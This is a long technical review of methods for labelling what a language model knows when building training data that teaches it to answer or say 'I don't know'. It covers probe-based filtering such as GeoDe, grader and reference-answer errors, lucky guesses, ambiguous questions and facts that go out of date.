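An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, built a labelling method called GeoDe, for "geometric denoising". When they plotted the activations for questions a model had answered rightly and wrongly, the two groups overlapped near the plane and separated farther away. They concluded that labels near the plane are unreliable and that a developer should discard those questions. The question-only version of GeoDe has six steps:

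1. Ask the model 10,000 TriviaQA questions and grade each answer as right or wrong.
2. Train a logistic regression on the final-layer activations at the last token of each question.
3. Calculate the signed distance for each of the remaining 77,622 training questions.
4. Keep the 25% that are farthest from the plane in either direction, about 19,400 questions.
5. Label the questions on the positive side as known and those on the negative side as unknown.
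6. Fine-tune the model, with the reference answer as the target for known questions and "I don't know" for unknown ones.

(The paper prints the distance as an absolute value, which could never be negative, but step 5 depends on its sign.)

If the question about Burkina Faso is among the 77,622, the model never has to answer it. The question's label depends on whether the model's activations on it resemble those on questions the model got right, so a lucky guess of "Ouagadougou" can't cause it to be labeled known. But if the probe wrongly labels it known, the training target is a reference answer that the model could not have given.

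An and colleagues judge the trained models by a reliability score that combines four shares:

- known questions that the model answers correctly
- the model's answers that are correct
- unknown questions that it declines
- its refusals that are on unknown questions

The reliability score combines four shares: the share of the model's answers that are correct, the share of known questions it answers correctly, the share of its refusals that are on unknown questions, and the share of unknown questions it declines. A question counts as known if the original model answered it correctly. The first two shares give one F1 score (their harmonic mean), the last two give another, and reliability is the harmonic mean of these two F1 scores. Suppose a model gets 60 known and 40 unknown questions. It answers 45 of the known questions correctly and 5 wrongly, and declines 10. It declines 30 of the unknown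 questions and answers 10 wrongly. All four shares are then 75%, and so is the reliability score.

The table compares GeoDe with R-Tuning, here in the version that replaces answers to uncertain questions with a refusal, and with probe labels for randomly chosen questions:

| Source of the labels | Questions used | Llama3-8B, TriviaQA | Llama3-8B, Natural Questions | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions |
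|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One graded answer (R-Tuning) | Random | 74.4 | 58.7 | 75.0 | 58.7 |
| Question-only probe | Random | 75.7 | 62.5 | 73.3 | 59.4 |
| Question-only probe (GeoDe) | Farthest 25% | 77.1 | 64.0 | 77.6 | 61.6 |
| Question-and-answer probe | Random | 73.4 | 56.9 | 74.1 | 58.1 |
| Question-and-answer probe (GeoDe) | Farthest 25% | 76.7 | 63.3 | 75.6 | 60.0 |

Both versions of GeoDe beat R-Tuning in every column, by 0.6 to 5.3 points. They also beat it on a set of science questions and on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Most of the gain must come from choosing which questions to keep, since on randomly chosen questions the probe's labels beat R-Tuning's in only three of eight comparisons.

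An and colleagues tested that choice on Qwen3-8B by training on three groups of equal size. With the question-only probe, the farthest quarter gave a reliability of 77.6 on TriviaQA, a middle quarter gave 74.6 and the nearest quarter 73.2. With the question-and-answer probe, the scores were 75.6, 74.1 and 70.5. The middle group's results with this second probe are identical to those for randomly chosen questions on both datasets, so one set may be a copying error. The groups may also have differed in their mix of known and unknown questions, and in a separate experiment, a larger share of known questions in the training data raised the number of both correct and wrong answers.

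They also split the questions into ten bins by distance from the plane and found that the probe's AUC was below 0.6 in the nearest bin, close to guessing. This would happen even with a very good probe, because it gives questions near the plane a probability of about one half, and if the probabilities are accurate, about half of the answers will be right. Some of these questions may have bad labels, but others may be ones the model gets right half the time.

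### GeoDe against ten attempts

If the benefit comes from dropping doubtful questions, a developer can get much of it without a probe. An and colleagues tested a rule that samples ten answers to each question and keeps only the questions with ten right answers or ten wrong ones. The reliability scores for Qwen3-8B were:

| Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| GeoDe, question only | 77.6 | 61.6 |
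| GeoDe, question and answer | 75.6 | 60.0 |
| Ten right or ten wrong | 76.2 | 60.0 |

The question-only version beats the simple rule by 1.4 points on TriviaQA and 1.6 on Natural Questions, but the other version is slightly worse than the rule on TriviaQA and level with it on Natural Questions. The win also depends on keeping 25% of the questions. The question-only version scored 75.6 and 59.4 when the researchers kept 50%, and 73.4 and 57.4 when they kept 12.5%, all below the simple rule. If they chose 25% because it did best on these test sets, the comparison is biased in GeoDe's favour. The scores are averages of three training runs for one model, without error bars, so the result is closer to a tie than a clear win.

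A better argument for GeoDe is that it requires less sampling and grading. Ten attempts at each of the 77,622 remaining questions would produce about 776,000 answers to grade. GeoDe needs 10,000 graded answers, and then the model only has to read each remaining question once. GeoDe still needs reference answers, because the targets for known questions use them.

### Using a probe to choose what the model learns to say

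Newman, Ravichander and colleagues had used probes on long answers earlier, in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025). They had three 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral, Llama 2 and Gemma, write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. Each model wrote ten responses to each prompt, and a language model split the responses into single claims. The researchers then compared two filters. The first was MiniCheck, an external fact-checking model that compared each claim with a Wikipedia text. The second was a logistic regression on the model's own middle-layer activations at the last token of the claim. If any claims passed the filter, the researchers merged them into a training response. If none did, they wrote a refusal.

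For Mistral's biographies, the share of claims that the source text supported was

- 29.6% before fine-tuning,
- 54.9% after training on the human-written texts,
- 53.4% after training on a random selection of the model's own claims,
- 69.5% with MiniCheck's selection, and
- 76.6% with the probe's selection.

The probe's selection gave the highest share for all three models on all three kinds of text, although its lead over MiniCheck was only 0.1 points for Llama 2's plot summaries. Surprisingly, the probe's selection produced more accurate models even though it contained more false claims than MiniCheck's.

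Newman and colleagues think the probe selects claims familiar to the model, so training on them does not encourage it to make claims about unfamiliar people. In line with this, the advantage over MiniCheck was generally largest for rarely mentioned subjects. But the claims that only the probe accepted were also less detailed than those that only MiniCheck accepted. Training on "she was a politician" instead of "she entered parliament in 1974" could teach a model to make vaguer claims, which are easier to get right. The researchers kept the number of claims equal, but that doesn't control for how detailed the claims are.

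The improvement came with large drawbacks under either filter. Mistral's biographies shrank from 63 claims to about 11, and after training on the probe's selection, the model refused 29% of requests, up from 1%. For Llama 2, the probe rejected every claim in the human-written biographies, which left nothing to train on.

### Can a probe improve on the grades it learned from?

GeoDe's probe learns from one graded answer per question, the same kind of label that it is supposed to improve. It can still improve on these labels because they are correct on average, so random errors in the grades largely cancel out. For example, if the model gets 80% of a group of similar questions right, a probe that cannot tell them apart gives them all a probability of about 80% and labels them all known.

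Systematic errors do not cancel out. If the grader rejects every unusual spelling of a foreign name, the probe will learn that the model doesn't know foreign names. A probe may also treat a confident error as knowledge, because Cheang and colleagues argue that activations mainly show whether the model is recalling something. Mistral 7B had plainly been trained on text about A. A. Milne, but in Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' experiments it gave his birth year as 1892 instead of 1882, and this was one of its highest-scoring wrong answers.

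Newman and colleagues trained a probe on MiniCheck's verdicts, and it gave better training data than MiniCheck did, but not more accurate verdicts. GeoDe tests more directly whether a probe can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. For randomly chosen questions, the probe's labels were usually no better than the original grades.

### Difficulty and topic

A probe could also predict whether the model will answer correctly without detecting anything about what the model knows. If a model gets most science questions right and most history questions wrong, a probe that recognizes only the subject will predict correctness well.

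Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well clues in the question alone predict whether a model will answer correctly. They trained a classifier to make this prediction for Llama 3 8B, using only a representation of the question from a separate text model with 22.7 million parameters. That model is too small to store many facts, and the classifier had no access to Llama's activations. The classifier's AUC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

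On ParaRel, the text-only classifier scored 0.83 and a probe of Llama's activations scored 0.89. On subjects that were not in the training data, the classifier fell to 0.58 and the probe to 0.70. Much of the probe's original success therefore came from recognizing the subject, but it still clearly outperformed the classifier on new subjects.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found the same pattern with a much stronger text-only classifier, based on OpenAI's text embeddings. For each of six models, they trained this classifier and a probe on TriviaQA. On other TriviaQA questions, the classifier outperformed the probe for five of the six models. On new questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, the probe did better in 17 of 18 comparisons. For the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, the probe's AUC on the city questions was 0.88, compared with 0.67 for the classifier. Some models also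 answered "I don't know" without being invited to, and those questions had the lowest probe scores. This suggests the probe's direction reflects something close to the model's own confidence.

These results partly answer the objection, because probes do detect something about the model. But GeoDe trains its probe on TriviaQA and applies it to more TriviaQA, the setting in which the text-only classifier did better. An and colleagues did not compare GeoDe with such a classifier. It might have selected questions just as well, in which case the activations would not explain GeoDe's results.

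### New wording and new material

A probe would save the most work if a developer could train it once and use it on any question. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to see how far they transfer. They scored each by how well it put answers in order of quality, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The table shows average results for Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of short-answer questions. The last column uses the probability that the model gave to its own answer, which requires no training:

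| Training data for the probe | Middle-layer probe | Final-layer probe | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Several other datasets, some with the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset with the same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets with a different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset with a different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

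On familiar material, the middle-layer probe was slightly better than the answer probability, but on anything else it was worse. (For Gemma 2 9B, it was worse even on familiar material.) The probe on the final layer, which is the layer GeoDe uses, did poorly on new data. Linear probes were sometimes less robust than the small neural networks in the table. On long answers, most probes were close to chance outside the dataset they were trained on.

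Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, are more optimistic. They trained probes on simple true and false statements about subjects such as cities and animals, and used one to filter Llama 3.1 8B's answers to TriviaQA questions. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and accuracy rose from 55% overall to 64% among those accepted, so it removed about four wrong answers for every right one. Probes also transferred better in more capable models. Those trained on positive statements failed on negated ones in all six subjects for Llama 2 7B but worked in all six for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, though the paper counted anything better than chance as working.

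Differences in training material may explain part of the disagreement. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that a model has some directions that separate true from false in many areas and others that work in only one. A probe trained on a single kind of text can pick up a mixture of both. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well between five kinds of truth, including empirical facts and logic, but barely beat chance (AUC of about 0.55) when the model changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the material worked well on every kind.

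For labelling, the simplest remedy is to grade a few hundred answers from each new dataset and retrain the probe. Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes can still work well when trained and tested on the same new material, so the activations still contain the information but represent it differently. Retraining may not help with unusual wording. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements by adding typos, changing the word order or translating them into French and Spanish. Probes of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96 on the original statements. The AUC fell as the text became less like the model's training data, even though the researchers trained new probes on each altered version. It also fell for questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

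What a probe's score measures may also change during a conversation. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers and applied it again after a user asked the model to answer again. The score rose on 79 of the 80 questions on which the model repeated a wrong answer. It seemed to track the model's commitment to an answer more than whether the answer was true. The pattern held on new questions for Qwen2.5-7B, with some support from Llama 3 8B, but not for four other models. A developer can avoid the problem by training and using the probe only on first answers.

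## Label errors from grading, guessing and prompting

Most ways of labelling questions depend on grading a model's answers, and a faulty grader repeats its mistakes however many answers the developer samples.

### String matching

Cheng and colleagues searched each response for the reference answer, a method called string matching. Their figure of about 90% agreement between string matching and human graders on TriviaQA comes from *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, in which Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) graded the answers of five systems by hand. Agreement on Natural Questions was lower but still above 80%. A second human grader agreed with the first on at least 95% of the Natural Questions answers.

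Nearly all the program's errors push labels toward "unknown". On Natural Questions, the human graders accepted 78.8% of GPT-4's answers and the program accepted 61.8%, a gap of 17.0 points. The two disagreed on 17.5% of the answers, so almost every disagreement was over a right answer that the program rejected. (Another table in the paper gives the human score as 80.3%, which would make the gap larger than the total disagreement.) The program therefore rejected more than a fifth of GPT-4's right answers on Natural Questions and, by the same calculation, about 9% on TriviaQA.

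When the grading program rejects a correct answer, often only the format differs from the reference. For example, it rejects "September 8, 2010" if the reference is "8 September 2010". It can also wrongly accept a response that contains the right words without asserting them, as in "It's either Bamako or Ouagadougou."

Cheng and colleagues' labels for Natural Questions are probably worse than the 80% figure suggests, because Cheng and colleagues used all 3,610 questions. Wang and colleagues discarded 16% of those questions before grading, mostly because the answer had changed over time or the reference answer was plainly wrong. They discarded only 3% of their TriviaQA questions. Llama-2-7b-chat seemed to know the answers to far fewer of the Natural Questions than of the TriviaQA questions, but some of that difference may come from the grading and the reference answers.

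### Language models as graders

Many developers now grade answers with a language model, called a judge. On short questions with a single answer, a judge can be about as reliable as a second human grader. In *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 agreed with a human grader on 98.0% of such answers. Agreement is lower on harder material. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports 90.1–93.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol on questions about obscure facts, *ListQA* (2026) reports 92.8% for individual items in list answers, and *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports 88.3% for legal questions.

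These judges err in different directions. In the legal test, 10.8% of all answers were correct but rejected by the judge, some for not being specific enough, and only 0.9% were wrong but accepted. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, was slightly more generous than the human graders and counted 1.4 percentage points more answers as fully correct. A developer has to grade a sample by hand to find out whether a particular judge is too strict or too generous.

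The labelling rule can magnify small grading errors. Suppose a judge rejects 2% of right answers at random. If a question is labelled known only when all ten responses are graded correct, 18% of the questions that the model always gets right will be labelled unknown. If one correct response is enough, those rejections hardly matter, but if the judge accepts 1% of wrong answers, about 10% of the questions that the model never gets right will be labelled known. A cutoff of seven out of ten is much less sensitive to both kinds of error.

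In *SimpleQA Verified*, a corrected version of the SimpleQA test, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) located a judge's weak points by having it grade each response ten times at a high temperature, then reading the responses whose grades varied most. The judge had trouble with approximate numbers, claims that the information did not exist, vague partial refusals, and right answers that included extra information.

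For numbers, they added an accepted range to the reference answer. For example, the reference answer for how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 is 8,282. The old judge rejected 8,333, but the new one accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Adding such ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5% to 58.4% without any change to the model.

### Wrong reference answers

Even a perfect grader gives a bad label if the reference answer is wrong. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen et al., 2024), the OpenAI paper that introduced SimpleQA, estimates that about 3% of the benchmark's questions are faulty. After two people had agreed on every reference answer, a third answered 1,000 of the questions, and the automatic grader rejected 56 of those answers. The grader was mistaken in 15 cases and the third person in 13. The other 28 exposed a problem with the question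 or its reference answer, such as reputable sources that gave different dates.

Older test sets can be much worse. The R-Tuning experiments used MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, as a source of labels. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject. They estimate that 6.5% of the questions in the full set contain errors. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, and about a third of the 100 had a wrong reference answer. Excluding the faulty questions raised Llama 3.1 405B's virology score from 57% to 93%. A developer who took labels from the original set would have marked many virology questions as unknown for a model that knew nearly all the answers.

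Wrong references usually cause false "unknown" labels, because a model that knows the right answer will not match them. (A model that memorized the faulty test could match them, which Gema and colleagues suspect happened in law and formal logic.) These false labels make up a growing share of the "unknown" set as models improve. Take 1,000 questions, 30 of which have wrong references that the model never matches:

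| Share of answers the model knows | Questions labelled unknown | Labelled unknown but known | Share of "unknown" labels that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 612 | 12 | 2% |
| 90% | 127 | 27 | 21% |

Selecting hard questions concentrates errors in the same way. When building their test, Haas and colleagues repeatedly favoured questions that three leading models got wrong. They then removed 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions (12%) because the questions were ambiguous or the sources conflicted. That is four times the error rate Wei and colleagues estimated for SimpleQA as a whole, although the two groups used different criteria.

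A developer who can check only some of the reference answers should start with questions where a strong model repeatedly gives the same answer and is marked wrong. The model will be confidently wrong on some of these, but their reference answers are more likely to be wrong than those in a random sample.

### Lucky guesses

Lucky guesses lead developers to label some questions "known" when the model doesn't know the answers, especially on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest. It will get a quarter of the other 60% right, which is 15% of all the questions. With one attempt per question, the developer labels 55% of the questions "known", and 27% of those labels (15 out of 55) are wrong. If the model knows only 10% of the answers, 69% of the "known" labels are wrong. Yes-or-no questions produce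 more of these errors because a random guess is right half the time.

Asking a question repeatedly helps reveal guessing only if the guess can change. A model that picks B whenever it is unsure will pick B every time, and if B is right, ten correct responses will look like solid knowledge. Shuffling the options between attempts prevents this. Calderon and colleagues asked each multiple-choice question eight times, with the right answer in each of the four positions twice, so a model that always picks B gets two out of eight.

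If the model instead makes a fresh random guess each time, the benefit of repetition depends on the labelling rule. The table uses the model that knows 40% of the answers:

| Rule for "known" | Questions labelled known | Share of those labels that are lucky guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Right in one attempt | 55% | 27% |
| Right in both of two attempts | 44% | 9% |
| Right in all of three attempts | 41% | 2% |
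| Right in at least five of eight attempts | 42% | 4% |
| Right in at least one of eight attempts | 94% | 57% |

Requiring a model to answer correctly on all three of three attempts removes nearly all the lucky guesses. But counting a question as known if at least one of eight attempts is correct makes the labels far worse than using a single attempt.

Shuffling the options does not help when a model picks one for a superficial reason, such as its length, because the model will pick that option wherever it appears. A model may also recognize an answer that it cannot produce. Most of the models that Calderon and colleagues tested did worse on the reverse questions when they had to write the answer, but not in multiple choice. A "known" label from a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence that a model can answer the same question without the options.

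### Prompts and reasoning

A model that knows a fact can still fail a question because of how the developer asks it. A tight limit on response length can cut off a model that restates the question before answering. The model may know the fact in English but not in Swahili, or it may misunderstand what kind of answer the examples in the prompt call for. These problems mostly cause false "unknown" labels, but a prompt that gives away part of the answer can cause a false "known" label.

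Rephrasing a clear question may matter less. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that closely followed Wikipedia's wording with more natural versions, and found no significant difference in 104 statistical tests across 13 models. But the tests compared overall results, so some questions could have changed from known to unknown while others changed the other way.

Reasoning before answering makes a much larger difference. In the same experiments, it let reasoning models recall 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. For the leading models, 10–20% of all the facts were accessible only with reasoning, and labels made with reasoning off would mark these as unknown.

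Those errors would mainly affect questions about obscure subjects. Reasoning raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages, compared with 11 points for the most-visited. A model trained on labels from direct answers could therefore learn to refuse such questions, even though reasoning would have helped it most there.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues investigated why reasoning helps with facts that need no deduction. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the original length. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was 26.2% with this filler and 20.6% without reasoning, so part of the benefit comes from more computation. Recalling related facts also helps. The model gave a wrong name when asked directly for the tenth king of Nepal, but answered correctly after listing the kings in order.

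Reasoning can also cause a model to answer incorrectly. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of final answers were right when all the checkable facts in the reasoning were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Differences in question difficulty explain some of that gap, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared responses to the same question.

A knowledge label holds only for the conditions in which the developer made it, so it is safest to collect responses with the prompt, reasoning setting and length limit that the released model will use. If users can switch reasoning on and off, the developer needs separate labels for each setting, which adds to the cost. Calderon and colleagues say that testing one leading model on their 2,150 facts, with and without reasoning, costs about $500.

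### Retrieved documents

Documents in the prompt can change the labels even more than reasoning does. The best model that Haas and colleagues tested answered 55.3% of SimpleQA Verified correctly without tools, but they report near-perfect results when models can use tools such as search. So almost every "unknown" label made without search would be wrong for a model that can search.

Irrelevant documents can make a model fail questions it could otherwise answer. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) tested Llama and Qwen models without documents to sort questions into SliCK's four categories, then gave the models ten passages with each question. When all ten were irrelevant, the models gave fewer right answers and refused more often, even on HighlyKnown questions.

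Documents also affect labels based on consistency. The researchers used the Brier score to measure how well agreement among 16 responses predicted whether the answer was right. The score is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, so 0 is perfect. On English questions, it was 0.127 without documents, 0.192 with ten irrelevant passages and 0.026 when one of the ten was helpful. A consistency threshold chosen without documents may therefore give poor labels for a model that uses search.

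Training models with R-Tuning made over-refusal worse. Over-refusal decreased when the researchers added helpful and irrelevant passages to the training prompts and chose each target according to what the model knew and what the passages contained. With this method, the target for the same question can be an answer when the prompt includes a helpful passage and a refusal when it doesn't.

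## Ambiguous questions, changing facts and disputed answers

A well-informed model can fail to match a carefully chosen reference answer even when the grader makes no mistakes. The question may have several meanings, the fact may have changed since someone wrote the answer, or the sources may disagree. If the developer then labels the question as unknown to the model, the model learns to deny knowledge it has.

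### Questions with several meanings

"What is the capital of Georgia?" has two right answers, Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the US state. A question is ambiguous if it has more than one reasonable meaning and the answers differ. Suppose the reference answer is "Tbilisi". A model that knows both capitals might answer "Tbilisi" in five of ten responses and "Atlanta" in the other five. Its sampled accuracy would be 0.5, and a strict threshold would label the question "unknown". A model that has never heard of the US state knows less, but it would answer "Tbilisi" all ten times, so the question would be labeled "known".

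Ambiguous questions are common. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, had crowdworkers search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions from Natural Questions. In the development set, 51% of the questions had more than one answer, as did 56% in the test set. The people who asked these questions had not meant to be vague, and the ambiguity often appears only after some reading. For example, the first Harry Potter film "came out" on 4 November 2001 if that means the London premiere, and on 16 November if it means the release in cinemas.

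A question can have several different answers without being ambiguous. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) give the example "Where is the Colosseum?" Rome, Italy and Europe are all true answers. They call a question ambiguous only if its valid answers contradict each other. By this standard, 206 AmbigQA questions that earlier methods flagged as ambiguous are clear.

Differences in level of detail still cause grading errors. If the reference answer is "16 November 2001" and the model answers "2001", string matching rejects the response. If the reference is "2001" and the model gives the full date, string matching accepts it because the date contains the year. Whether "2001" deserves credit depends on what the user wanted, so the simplest fix is to specify the level of detail in the question. A model may know the year a film was released but not the day, in which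 case "In what year?" and "On what date?" should get different labels.

### Uncertainty about the question and about the answer

Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, separate a model's uncertainty about what a question means from its uncertainty about the answer. If *q* is the question, *d* one of its possible meanings and *a* an answer, then

*P*(*a* | *q*) = Σ *P*(*a* | *d*) · *P*(*d* | *q*), summed over all meanings *d*

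Suppose a model takes "Georgia" to mean the country 60% of the time, and names the right capital 95% of the time under either meaning. It will answer "Tbilisi" in 0.6 × 0.95 = 57% of its responses. This figure understates how well the model knows the capital, because nearly all of the uncertainty is about which Georgia the question means.

The researchers tested Google's PaLM, a model from 2022, with a prompt that showed it how to restate an ambiguous question before answering. They collected ten responses to each question and measured confidence as the share that matched the model's answer at temperature 0. The table compares this measure with the probability the model gave to its answer. The figures are AUCs for telling right answers from wrong ones, where an answer to any of the question's meanings counted as right:

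| Questions | Answer probability | Share of matching responses |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, unambiguous only | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| AmbigQA | 0.731 | 0.821 |

Agreement between responses is much more reliable than answer probability when questions are ambiguous, but it was little help in identifying them. The best method identified ambiguous questions with 58% accuracy, compared with 53% for calling every question ambiguous. High agreement is some evidence that an answer is right under one of the question's meanings. When agreement is low, the model may not know the fact, or the question may be vague.

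A developer can test what a model knows about an ambiguous question by rewriting the question once for each meaning and labelling the versions separately. If the model can name the capitals of both Georgia the country and Georgia the US state, "I don't know" is the wrong target for "What is the capital of Georgia?" A better target is "Do you mean the country or the US state?", or a response that gives both capitals. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) provides 5,653 ambiguous questions, each with a clarifying question that InstructGPT drafted and people revised where necessary.

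Models rarely ask clarifying questions without training. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave 1,000 AmbigQA questions to ten models, the newest of which was GPT-4.1. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognized 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When given only the question, they nearly always answered it. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. The models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so the gap between recognizing ambiguity and acting on it is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

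### Training a model to ask what the user means

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, argue that the training data should reflect the ambiguity that the model itself can perceive. A model that has heard of only one "national championship" has no reason to ask which one the user means. Their method works as follows:

1. Ask the model the questions in AmbigQA's training set, and keep the ones it handles correctly as examples of good responses.
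2. Have the model rewrite each of the others to be more specific, using what it knows.
3. Calculate the average entropy of the model's word predictions over the original question and over the rewritten one. The first minus the second is the information gain.
4. If the gain is above a threshold, make a clarifying question the training target.
5. Fine-tune the model on equal numbers of both kinds of example.

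For instance, Llama 2 7B expanded "How many pages in a brave new world?" to specify the 1932 edition of Aldous Huxley's book, and the resulting target is a question about which edition the user means.

Mistral 7B, trained on 1,382 examples, reached an F1 score of 83.5 for detecting ambiguous questions on a modified version of TriviaQA. Training on all 10,036 human-labeled AmbigQA examples gave 76.4. But the researchers made that test by having GPT-4o turn clear questions into vague ones, which may be easier to detect than accidentally ambiguous ones. On questions from another dataset that were missing a place or date, no method scored above 45.

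Lee and colleagues object that a definition tied to one model changes whenever the model does. This is a fair criticism of a general ambiguity detector, but honesty training data has to fit one model anyway. Kim and colleagues have evidence that the fit matters. When they chose the questions with the lowest information gain from those that people had marked as ambiguous, the trained model detected ambiguity worse than with any other selection they tried.

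A more serious problem is that the method starts from every question the model got wrong, including clear ones whose answers it did not know. If rewriting one of these happens to lower the entropy, the model learns to ask what the user means when it should admit ignorance. The training data contain no "I don't know" responses to correct this.

### Facts that change

Suppose a dataset from 2018 asks "Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom?" and gives the reference answer "Theresa May". A developer uses it in December 2026 to label three models:

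| Model's training text ends in | Model's answer | Label | Correct in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Theresa May | Known | No |
| 2025 | Keir Starmer | Unknown | No |
| November 2026 | Andy Burnham | Unknown | Yes |

The most outdated model gets the only "known" label and learns to answer without hedging. The up-to-date model learns to say it doesn't know who the prime minister is. Updating the reference answer to "Andy Burnham" corrects both labels, but the middle model is still difficult to label. It knows who held the office when its training text ended, and it cannot tell from the question that someone else has taken over. A good target would be "As of 2025 it was Keir Starmer, but that may have changed."

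Zhang and Choi (2021) estimate in *SituatedQA* that the answers to about 16.5% of the questions in Natural Questions depend on when or where someone asks them. Of 476 questions they used to test whether models were up to date, 209 had a different answer in February 2021 than in 2018. A closed-book model trained on text up to early 2019 got 29% of the questions right when the answer had not changed and 5% when it had.

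Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, checked five popular datasets against the web in July 2025. The last column below multiplies their two figures to give the share of each whole dataset that was out of date:

| Dataset | Questions whose answers can change | Share of those out of date | Share of all questions out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2.2% | 37% | 0.8% |
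| Natural Questions | 10.2% | 24% | 2.5% |
| SelfAware | 11.2% | 28% | 3.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 19.6% | 37% | 7.2% |
| BoolQ | 13.8% | 64% | 8.8% |

Changing facts do not much affect TriviaQA, which many builders of honesty data use. These estimates are rough because the search program that looked up the current answers was right about 90% of the time in a manual check.

Their figures for how often outdated reference answers cause a model to be marked wrong are less reliable. They report that GPT-4o mini gave the current answer but was marked wrong on 24.1% of the changeable Natural Questions. Only 24.2% of those questions were out of date, so the model would have known almost every fact that had changed. Yet it answered only 37% of all the changeable questions correctly by current facts, which would leave it right on just 17% of those that had not changed. There is no obvious reason for a model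 to know new facts so much better than old ones, and errors in the automatic comparison of answers seem a more likely explanation.

### Dates, updates and filters

Adding a date to a question fixes its answer permanently. The answer to "Who was the prime minister of the United Kingdom on 1 January 2018?" will always be "Theresa May". Zhang and Choi added phrases such as "as of 2017" to questions. When they did this to questions whose answers had not changed, their closed-book model's accuracy fell from 27.2% to 19.5%. Fine-tuning on dated questions recovered most of the loss. The models were small by today's standards, but it seems sensible to add dates only where the answer can change.

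Another option is to keep the reference answers up to date. In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) created FreshQA, a set of 600 questions that includes questions about facts that almost never change, facts that change over several years and facts that change within a year. They gave each question a date for its next review and left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week.

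An outdated model can look well informed even when the reference answer is current. When Vu and colleagues wrote their paper, *Succession* was the latest winner of the Emmy award for best drama series. It had also won in 2020, so a model trained in 2021 could answer correctly without any information about the later award.

Updating references takes continual work, so a developer may prefer to filter out questions whose answers change. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to identify such questions in seven languages. Its average F1 score was 0.91, compared with 0.81 for GPT-4.1. It could remove questions such as "what city is the next winter olympics in" from the Natural Questions dataset. The dataset's answer is Beijing, which the researchers corrected to Milan, but that answer has also been out of date since the 2026 Games.

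A model's own uncertainty is a poor substitute for such a filter. In the 11 open models that Pletenev and colleagues tested, uncertainty correlated at only 0.17 to 0.35 with whether the answer could change. A model can name the same prime minister every time, years after that person left office, so labels based on agreement among its answers will miss many outdated ones.

Filtering prevents false labels, but it also removes the questions that could teach a model to say how old its information is. For an assistant that people will ask about current events, it would be better to keep some of these questions and use target answers that say what date they apply to.

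### Answers on which sources disagree

Historians disagree about when Genghis Khan was born, and the years they propose include 1155, 1162 and 1167. A model trained on their work may give all three years in different responses. If the reference answer is 1162, the model's sampled accuracy will be low and the question will probably count as unknown. A model whose only source on his birth is one encyclopedia entry might answer "1162" every time, and the question would then count as known.

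If a model has learned that historians disagree about a man's birth year, the target response should report the disagreement: "His birth year is uncertain. Historians have proposed 1155, 1162 and 1167." If the evidence favours one year, the response should say so. "I don't know" would mislead the user by suggesting that the answer is available elsewhere and that a search would settle the matter. It is the right target for a model that has learned nothing about the man's birth. It is also right when the user asks for the birth year of a minor official whose birth certificate survives but whom the model has never read about.

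Asking for clarification would not help here either, since the user's meaning is already clear. This is a problem for Lee and colleagues' definition of ambiguity, under which a question is ambiguous if it has valid answers that contradict each other. If each historian's date counts as valid, the question about Genghis Khan is ambiguous by that definition.

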